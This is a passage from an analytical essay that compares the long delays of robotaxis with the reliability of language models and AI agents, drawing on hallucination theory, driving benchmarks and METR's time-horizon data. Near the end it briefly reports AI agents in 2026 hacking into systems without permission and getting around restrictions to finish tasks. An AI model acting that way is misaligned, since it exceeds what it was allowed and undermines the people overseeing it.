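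That arguably happened with the taxi service he expected no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. Rather than mark the forecast wrong, he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived but still have humans in the loop. He also complained that Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about pickup locations. A reader in the Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, posted by calvinfo, called this sort of thing "rules lawyering".

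The accusation is fair for this forecast. In a 2019 note beside his table, Brooks said that a truly driverless service would have no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". Waymo's helpers answer questions but don't operate the car in the ordinary sense. In his latest scorecard, he says the term originally ruled out a remote driver "offering control inputs", but a suggested path that the software can reject is hardly a control input. By his own earlier wording, he was about eight years too pessimistic. His complaint about pick-up points is more reasonable, since he had specified arbitrary ones, but that shortcoming is small compared with the one he had predicted.

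He will probably be right about the 50 cities. In January 2026 he expected Waymo to reach ten cities that year if it kept its promises. Waymo grew faster than that and was in 13 metropolitan areas by September, but it would still need almost four times as many by the end of 2027 to reach 50.

His good forecasting record gives little support to the long-tail argument, because he gave a different reason for the delays. In 2021 he wrote that fairly common aspects of city and freeway driving had held the cars back before the really long tail became a factor. He had also based his forecasts on how slowly new technology spreads, and that reasoning applies to rockets as much as to neural networks.

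In 2025 Brooks added a forecast for the next ten years. He thinks that only Waymo and Zoox matter in the United States, and that the rate of human intervention will decide whether they make money. The forecast is still unresolved, and outsiders will find it hard to score while the companies keep that rate secret.

### Which version of the argument survives?

The claim that driverless cars would arrive late but eventually has proved the most accurate. They came years after the promised dates and now carry paying passengers in ordinary city traffic. Marcus said in 2016 that the problems could eventually be solved, so his forecast of an epic fail was an unnecessary mistake.

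The claim that they are useful only with humans standing by is also still true, but it is much less damaging than it was. An ordinary taxi needs its own driver, while Waymo had about one helper for every 43 cars in its fleet. If the number of cars per helper keeps rising, helpers will become a minor cost, though the power cut is a good reason not to assume this will happen smoothly.

Marcus's boldest claim, that present methods will never be enough, has been neither refuted nor confirmed. Refuting it would take cars that can drive almost anywhere on learned software alone, and Waymo's cars can't. But the claim was little help in predicting what happened next, because it led Marcus to expect an industry-wide failure, and a limited version of the technology succeeded. If Waymo published how many miles its cars drive between requests for human help, and the reasons for those requests, the data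 would show whether it is gradually removing the remaining humans or only using them efficiently.

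## Does the argument carry over to language models?

The argument carries over only partly to language models. Like self-driving systems, they do worse on things that are rare in their training data, and for one kind of fact there is a proof that a newly trained model must make errors. But a wrong answer usually does less harm than a crash, and a language model can take more time, look something up or decline to answer.

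### How driving differs from answering questions

Most of a language model's wrong answers cause little harm. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 because their legal research cited court cases that a language model had invented. That was expensive and embarrassing, but nobody was hurt. The analogy with driving is therefore weak, except where a mistake could do serious and irreversible harm.

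The analogy is also weakened because a user can ask a language model the same question again, while a car gets only one attempt at each left turn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, but anyone who sees three different dates can tell that the model is guessing. However, asking again won't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

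Extra computing time also helps language models, but a self-driving car doesn't have that time when a pedestrian steps into the road. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

The analogy between self-driving cars and language models is weaker for unusual events but stronger for obscure facts. In nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, driving straight and ordinary turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres, according to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026). Text is richer in unusual events, because people rarely write about an uneventful drive to work but do write about an overturned trailer. But people can ask a chatbot about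 anything, including millions of obscure facts, while a robotaxi company can limit where its cars go.

The largest difference is that companies can sell a language model before it is reliable. A robotaxi company has to keep a driver in the car until the software is safe enough, so unreliable software delays the launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT while it still made many mistakes, partly to get feedback from the public, according to *LLMs, anthropocentric thinking, accuracy, and self-driving*, a post on the blog apperceptive. The missed deadlines for cars are therefore little help in predicting when language models will reach the market. If the critics are right about language models, customers will find that checking the answers takes more effort than the answers save.

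The same post argued that chatbots and driverless cars both produce the most likely response without indicating how well founded it is. Language models still have this fault, but Waymo's cars now request help when a scene is unclear.

### Facts that appear only once

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which it can't work out from any pattern. The minimum error rate is roughly the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

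Suppose a tiny training set mentions birthdays ten times. Five are of Einstein's birthday, three are of Marie Curie's, and two are of private individuals who each appear in one obituary. Two facts appear exactly once, so the singleton rate is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.

A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of mentions that are of people who came up only once to estimate how often the next mention will be of someone new. If that share is a fifth, about a fifth of future mentions will probably be of people who haven't come up at all. The model can't have learned their birthdays. If it gives a date anyway, it will be right about one time in 365, so it will get nearly 20% of all birthday questions wrong.

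Ten mentions are far too few for the formal result, which holds with at least 99% probability and subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. δ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text. With 10,000 examples, the correction that depends on N is about 0.9, so the formula gives no minimum error rate. With 100 million examples, the correction shrinks to about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated base model with a singleton rate of 20% would then get at least 18% of the questions wrong.

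Training tends to keep δ small, because a model that is miscalibrated in this sense could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in simulations that the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the singleton rate. They could also break this link by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which halved the number of false statements in some cases but made the model less well calibrated.

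This is the closest formal parallel to Mobileye's derivation for driving. Both results apply only when nothing else in the data reveals the answer to a rare case. Kalai and Vempala distinguished arbitrary facts from systematic ones, which follow from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. A model has to read somewhere that *The Shining* came out in 1977, but it could work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen those two numbers together.

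An overturned trailer is more like the two numbers than like the publication date, because the right response follows from general knowledge about large objects in the road. The theorem therefore supports Marcus's claim about outliers when the outlier is an obscure fact. It doesn't show that a network must fail at reasoning in unusual circumstances, a claim that matters much more to his argument.

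The earlier version of the result also relies on narrow assumptions, including that every statement missing from the training data is about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption about probabilities, one form of the bound no longer constrains anything once the training set is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

### Declining to answer and looking things up

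Kalai and colleagues stress that these errors are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple program that never makes things up, because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. In the birthday example, a model that declined questions about people missing from its training data would still answer about 80% of the questions, and could get all of those right.

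A chatbot can decline to answer a question much more easily than a car can stop driving, because the car first has to find somewhere safe to stop. But developers have had little reason to train models to decline. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know".

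They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right would then score 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 on average, so the model would do better to decline.

Web search can help more, because it may find the one obituary that mentions a birthday, so the fact doesn't have to be in the model's weights. But if the search finds nothing, the usual scoring still rewards a guess, and searching won't stop a model from miscounting letters.

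Marcus can claim some credit for this remedy. In 2024 he pointed out that people still use calculators and databases when they need precision, and that no training set could include every large multiplication. A language model that uses a search engine or a calculator is, at least loosely, the kind of hybrid he recommends.

### Rare facts and reworded questions

A model may also fail to produce a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. Then they asked four questions about each fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, a model might have to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first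 gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without time to reason they failed this test on 25% to 33% of them. They had stored obscure facts almost as often as well-known ones, but their recall of the obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. They also had more trouble with the reversed questions, although they recognised the right answer just as well when it appeared in a list.

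Marcus would expect this pattern, because the models did worse when a question differed from the form in which they had learned the fact. But letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, so they could improve without a new kind of AI. The study can't show how models handle facts they saw only once, because most facts on Wikipedia probably appear in many other places.

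In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for more obscure facts in web pages that developers' quality filters usually discard. They wrote 1,094 questions on which sources disagree and put them to 32 models without web access. The three strongest models gave no documented answer, or included a wrong one, on less than 3% of the questions. The best of them, Kimi K3, gave both documented answers only 52.4% of the time.

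The 52.4% is less serious than it sounds. One question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which one source gives as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. Leaving out one of these dates is not a serious failure, and Mother Teresa is not an obscure subject. The low rate of outright failure is more informative, and that rate fell sharply as models got larger. In the Qwen3.5 family, it dropped from 81% for a model with 2 billion weights to 8.5% for one with 397 billion. Larger models evidently cover more of the tail, though even a 2% failure rate would be far too high for a car.

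### Problems built to be unfamiliar

Some tests are meant to rule out memorization altogether. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out by trying things, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

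Developers knew the format by then, so the puzzles were a little more familiar than in March. But memorised answers can't explain such a rise, which is hard to reconcile with the flat claim that current systems are "lousy at outliers".

The scores are much weaker evidence of reliability. A failed puzzle does no harm, and Astra's score depended heavily on the software around the model. Even a perfect score on 100 puzzles would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for cars. To show that it is below one in a million, a model would have to solve about 3 million puzzles in a row.

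Uzunoglu and colleagues give a reason why models might produce new ideas and still be unreliable. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would have a given effect on gene activity. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result too recent for the model to have seen. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once, a condition that also leads to more false statements.

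In their theory, discoveries and falsehoods both come from a set of plausible statements that the training data neither confirm nor rule out. If half of these are true, a model that draws on them will produce about one falsehood for every discovery. In science this can be worthwhile, because people can test the proposals and throw out the bad ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that AI models have already contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials. A counterexample is useful no matter how many failed attempts came before it. A driverless car can compare several paths before it moves, but it then has to take one and can't undo a collision.

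### Is medicine the next disappointment?

Medicine is more like driving than most uses of language models are, because mistakes can kill and some patients have conditions that a doctor may see only once in a career. Marcus expected the troubles of driverless cars to recur in medicine, among other fields.

Language models still do badly at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Rare diseases matter a great deal here, because a doctor who leaves one off the list may never order the test for it. In a study quoted by Science-Based Medicine, every model failed at this task more than 80% of the time. The models did much better at naming the final diagnosis, with failure rates from 9% to 39%.

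The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because a list can be incomplete in many ways while a final diagnosis is usually right or wrong. A physician writing for the site concluded that the models weren't good enough to practise medicine, and estimated that a newly trained doctor knows what to do about 95% of the time when no rare or unusual cases come up. So inexperienced doctors also have trouble with the long tail, but they usually have senior colleagues to ask.

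Letting a person decide how to use a model's advice doesn't necessarily improve the result. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* summarises a randomised study that Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. On their own, language models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of realistic scenarios, while members of the public using the same models identified it less than 34.5% of the time. The models chose the right next step, such as seeking urgent care, in 56.3% of cases, and the people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

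Most of the drop in accuracy at identifying conditions therefore arose in the exchange between the person and the model, perhaps because people left out symptoms or misjudged the replies. This differs from the failure Marcus predicted, because the models evidently contained the medical knowledge. But it is a problem for anyone who assumes that a human will catch a system's mistakes.

None of these figures separates rare diseases from common ones, so they don't show whether the long tail is holding medical AI back. A better test would be to give models and doctors the same common and rare cases. If the models' error rate rose much more steeply than the doctors' on the rare cases, the analogy with cars would hold.

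### Language models on unusual roads

Car developers now use language models to interpret rare road scenes, as Waymo does in the slow pathway of its software. Wagner and colleagues tested how well this works using KITScenes LongTail, a dataset they released in March 2026. They have since used it to test newer models. The dataset contains 1,000 nine-second scenes from two years of driving in south-west Germany, including accidents, road closures, construction zones and bad weather.

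Each model received camera images, the car's recent path and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and had to plan the car's path for the next five seconds. A path like an expert driver's scored 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scored 7, a reasonable path that ignored the instruction scored 4, and a crash scored 0. Models that reason in words also had to describe what they were going to do, and the researchers checked whether the planned path matched the description.

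| Model | Type | Average score out of 10 | Scenes where the path fully matched the stated plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | Driving world model | 2.7 | Not applicable |
| UniAD | Standard end-to-end | 3.3 | Not applicable |
| DMAD | Standard end-to-end | 3.5 | Not applicable |
| AutoVLA | Driving model that reasons | 3.1 | 29% |
| OneVL | Driving model that reasons | 3.9 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving model that reasons | 4.7 | 16% |
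| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model that reasons | 5.1 | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose | 3.6 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.1 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.2 | 33% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Most of them did, but AutoVLA scored below both standard end-to-end systems. The three general-purpose models all scored at least slightly higher than the standard systems, even though they had no special training in driving and saw only the front camera's current image. This supports Liu and Feng's hope that such models could supply background knowledge.

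The models often failed to act on that knowledge. In all ten reasoning models tested, the path disagreed with the stated plan in 50% to 97% of scenes. For eight of the ten, the plan was usually better than the path. When the researchers fed those models' stated actions into a simple model of a car's motion, the average scores rose. Waymo's car in San Antonio failed in a similar way when it detected floodwater and drove in anyway.

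The two best planners, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, were exceptions because their paths were better than their stated plans. Their scores rose slightly when the researchers hid the written reasoning from the part of the model that plans the path. Reasoning in words therefore can't explain why these two did best, and their training may matter more.

Other traffic in the test didn't react to the planned path, so a good score doesn't show that a car could drive safely. The scores correlated only moderately (0.59) with results from an interactive simulator. Some of the scenes also aren't very rare. The dataset counts night driving as part of the long tail because most nuScenes recordings were made in the daytime. Even with such ordinary scenes included, the best model averaged only about half the maximum score. This fits Waymo's decision to use a language model as an adviser and leave the driving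 to other networks.

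## Does the argument carry over to AI agents?

The argument carries over better to AI agents than to chatbots, because an agent works through many steps and one bad step can ruin the result. It's still weaker for agents than for cars, because programmers can catch and undo most of an agent's mistakes before they do harm, and companies can sell agents that need supervision while they work on reliability.

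### Karpathy's decade of agents

Karpathy compared agents with self-driving cars in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose transcript is titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy objected to talk of a "year of agents" and said agents would take a decade. He was thinking of an agent as something like an employee or an intern. He used coding agents daily and found them extremely impressive, but he thought they couldn't do an intern's job because they weren't intelligent enough, used computers poorly and didn't remember what people had told them.

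Karpathy's figure of ten years was an intuition. He had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, and he judged the remaining problems solvable but difficult.

Part of the disagreement is over what "agent" means. The programmer Simon Willison had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents when he heard the interview, and he noticed that Karpathy defined the term differently (Willison, 2025). If an agent is any language model that can take actions, agents already existed.

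Karpathy got much of his intuition from leading Tesla's self-driving work for five years. He cites the long wait for a product after his perfect ride around Palo Alto in 2014 as an example of what he calls the demo-to-product gap, which he thinks is widest where failures have the worst consequences. A demo that works 90% of the time has reached only the first "nine" of reliability, and 99% would be the second. He says his team at Tesla got through two or three nines during those years and had more to go.

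He thinks serious programming has the same problem, because one mistake could expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. He makes an exception for "vibe coding", casual programming in which people let an AI write the code and little depends on the result.

Patel raised several objections:

- Cars had to acquire basic perception and common sense, which agents now get from language models. Moving an agent into a new job might then be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much comes free, and said the models still had many gaps.
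- A car has to react immediately, so it can run only a small model. Karpathy roughly agreed, but expected some limits on speed for agents too, once very large numbers of people use them.
- Another copy of an agent costs far less than another car. Karpathy granted this completely and said that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical.

Patel and Karpathy are both partly right about common sense. Waymo's use of a Gemini-based model to interpret unusual scenes supports Patel's view. In the tests on German roads, however, most of the models were better at planning than at carrying out their plans, which supports Karpathy's.

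Patel also estimated that human drivers make about one mistake every seven years, and said that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. But he noted that an agent writes code constantly, so it would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner. A tiny error rate per task can therefore still mean frequent accidents, just as Waymo's fleet meets once-in-a-decade floods every week.

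### How errors compound over many steps

Suppose an agent's task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, so that each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 90%. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.99% of its steps right.

An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right, notices nine out of ten mistakes, undoes them and tries again. Each attempt at a step then has three possible results:

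- It succeeds, with probability 0.99.
- It fails and the agent notices, with probability 0.009. The agent then repeats the step.
- It fails and the agent doesn't notice, with probability 0.001. The task is ruined.

If the agent notices nine in ten of its mistakes and repeats the step whenever it notices one, the chance that the step ends well rises from 99% to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.001), or about 99.9%. Over 100 steps, the agent then succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. If it notices only half its mistakes, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

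This is a large advantage over cars, and it seems to be part of why agents have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes their progress mainly to greater reliability and "ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and tool use.

But an agent may be worst at noticing the mistakes that matter most to Marcus, which are those on unusual requests. If it misunderstands such a request, it may write a program that does the wrong thing and a test that the program passes. Errors in its steps also aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can make every step wrong.

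### What METR measures

The best-known test of how agents cope with longer tasks comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled human needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works like this:

1. METR pays experienced people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
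2. It normally runs the agent six times on each task, and a computer scores the results.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

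METR's original paper reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, a 3.3-fold increase each year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a larger set of tasks and gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or about a sevenfold increase each year. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% success rates are very similar.

Some forecasters have been too cautious about this trend, unlike the car makers, who were too optimistic. In January 2026, one forecaster expected the best 50% horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). The following month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader in that forecast. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of AI companies' computing budgets.

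The newest figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR has too few tasks that the best models fail, and it had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January set. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

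Critics also object to human time as a measure of difficulty. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* (May 2025) praised the care that had gone into METR's tasks but argued that the graph rested on a flawed premise. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, partly supports him. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

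This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but not the recent progress. OpenAI's o1 was already past the flat stretch in December 2024, with a horizon of 40 minutes. Fourteen months later, Opus 4.6's measured horizon was 18 times as long.

### Why is the 80% horizon so short?

The simplest model of an agent's failures comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Success then declines with length like the radioactivity of an isotope, and the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is

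S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting S to 0.8 gives t = h × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, and METR measured 27. The mismatch is smaller on the newer set, for which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures as of October 2026, but it goes the same way for each of these models:

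| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | Predicted by a constant failure rate | Predicted by a declining failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes | 44 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes | 109 minutes |

No single row settles much, because the margins of error are wide. For Opus 4.5, the measured 80% horizon could be anywhere from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the 95 that a constant rate predicts. But Ord himself gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data. In this formula, called a Weibull distribution,

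S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it declines as a task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, according to Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The last column of the table uses that value.

One explanation is that agents often fail early, perhaps by misreading the task, and become less likely to fail once they are on the right track. Another is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Ord's original model holds exactly within each group. But for all tasks together, the 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 41 minutes, or 0.21 times as long. Failures on the harder half lower the overall success rate even when the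 tasks are short.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that uneven difficulty is a large part of the explanation. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

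Marcus would expect failures to cluster like this, since he thinks systems do well on some kinds of problem and badly on others. But METR's results don't show whether GPT-5 failed because those tasks were unusual or just because they were hard. People are uneven too, and with a k of about 0.37, they are more uneven than the agents by Hamilton's measure.

The clustering matters to users because rerunning an agent doesn't help with a task it always fails. If the agent failed at random, the user could run it again and keep the attempt that passes the tests.

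### Are the nines arriving quickly?

METR's horizons give little direct evidence about the march of nines, because they are measured at success rates of 50% and 80%, both below the first nine (90%). METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The gap matters because curves that agree at 50% can differ widely at 99%. Ord points out that the Weibull formula gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data can't show which is right. He says much useful work requires 99% reliability.

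Still, the growth of the horizons allows a rough comparison with Karpathy's experience at Tesla. Suppose a user wants an agent to fail one tenth as often on tasks of a fixed length:

1. If the failure rate is constant, the horizon has to grow tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, this takes about 14 months.
2. If k is 0.6, the horizon has to grow by 10^(1/0.6), or 46-fold. This is 5.5 doublings, or about 24 months.
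3. Karpathy's team got through two or three nines in five years, so each took between 20 and 30 months.

On the more realistic assumption, agents are adding nines of reliability about as fast as Tesla's cars did. Opus 4.6 completed 70-minute tasks 80% of the time in February 2026. With k at 0.6 and the horizon still doubling every 131 days, the best agents would complete 99% of such tasks in late 2028 and 99.9% in late 2030. If the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach 99.9% in about 2033.

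These dates extend a curve well beyond its data, so they could easily be wrong by years. But they show that very fast growth in METR's headline figure is compatible with something like Karpathy's decade. He could still prove too pessimistic, because he says that each nine takes the same amount of work, not the same amount of time. If companies keep spending more, or agents do more of the work of improving agents, the later nines could take less time than the earlier ones.

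### Agents in real work

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents and very few "punishing" tasks. Drivers have to deal with many other agents, and their mistakes can have severe consequences, so METR's tests largely leave out two of the things that make driving hard.

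Some of the best evidence on what happens outside such tests comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports how the company's own researchers used coding agents. Success rates rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

An AI classifier judged whether the tasks behind this figure had succeeded, and OpenAI doesn't say how serious the interventions were. Some researchers may have stepped in because they had changed their minds. Agents that need interventions can still be useful. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running about three workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. Like Waymo's remote helpers, they could supervise several machines at once.

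The investor and writer Ramez Naam draws a harsher conclusion from OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and that the gap is growing.

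Some of that gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR's contractors start without knowledge of the project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which probably reflects unclear requests and work that a computer can't easily score. Naam's 16 minutes is also an estimate, because he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools.

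Work that passes automatic tests can still fail human review. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software problems. They objected to the code's quality or its failure to follow the project's conventions. This is a serious shortfall, though maintainers also reject many changes written by people.

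In November 2026, METR responded to such problems by adding longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

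Reinforcement learning is far easier when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Waymo's simulator can check whether a car has crashed, but no program can reliably tell whether a new research direction is good. This suggests that current agents have less trouble with rare situations than with work that has no clear test of success. An agent may meet such work every day, so the long-tail argument doesn't explain this weakness very well.

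### Why software is more forgiving than roads

When an agent changes a program, it usually works on a copy. Automatic tests can reject the change, a programmer can review it, and if a fault still gets through, the company can restore the previous version. An agent that fails one time in five may be well worth using if checking its work takes much less time than doing the work, while a car that fails that often has no comparable use without a driver.

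The protection disappears when the agent acts on the world directly. If it sends money to the wrong account, deletes a company's only copy of its records or publishes private data, restoring the old code won't help. Karpathy argues that the damage from bad software is almost unbounded, whereas a car crash injures the people nearby. So the comparison with cars fits agents that make payments or control live systems better than agents that draft code for somebody else to check.

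The same agent can be in either position, depending on what people allow it to do. Its equivalent of an operating domain is the tasks it may do, the files and accounts it may use, and the money it may spend. A travel agent of the kind Marcus described could search for flights without supervision, book any that cost less than $300, and ask for confirmation before booking anything more expensive.

GPT-5's results suggest that the right limits could be valuable. If a company knew in advance which third of two-hour tasks the agent would always complete, it could let the agent do those alone. Waymo can set its limits using a map or a weather forecast, but nobody has an equally simple way to recognise a safe software task before the agent has tried it. Six successes out of six are also weak evidence about any one task, since an agent that fails 39% of the time would still succeed six times in a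 row 5% of the time.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents hacked into systems without permission, but acting beyond instructions is a different failure from incompetence in rare situations. A robotaxi has no reason to try to leave its mapped area, while an agent might try to get around a restriction to finish its task. Limits on agents therefore have to withstand skilled attempts to bypass them.

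### What robotaxi history implies for timing

Waymo went through a long delay, then grew rapidly within set limits. Karpathy took his perfect ride around 2014, Waymo opened a driverless service in a Phoenix suburb in 2020, and its paid rides grew tenfold in the two years to 2026. If the agents of 2025 were where Google's car was in 2014 and progress at the same pace, companies would start to leave them unsupervised in a few kinds of work around 2031, and their use would spread quickly in the mid-2030s.

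That agrees with Karpathy's forecast, but only because he started from the same history. The answer also depends heavily on which demonstration you count from. Karpathy mentions a truck that drove itself in 1986, and counting from then would give a delay of more than 30 years. A single technology is also very little to extrapolate from.

There are good reasons to expect agents to spread faster than self-driving cars did. They are cheap to copy and, like chatbots, they can earn money before they are reliable, which helps pay for improving them.

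Unlike robotaxis, AI agents might also help to build their successors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants. So agents can speed up the development of more autonomous agents even while they still depend on people.

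It's hard to judge how strong this effect is. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Employees who used the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured speed-up. However, faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up a whole company by the same amount.

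Mother Jones also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI would rapidly improve itself. The history of robotaxis can't rule this out, because the car industry had no such feedback. But that history is a reason to be suspicious of a date one year away, especially one inferred from tasks that a computer can score.

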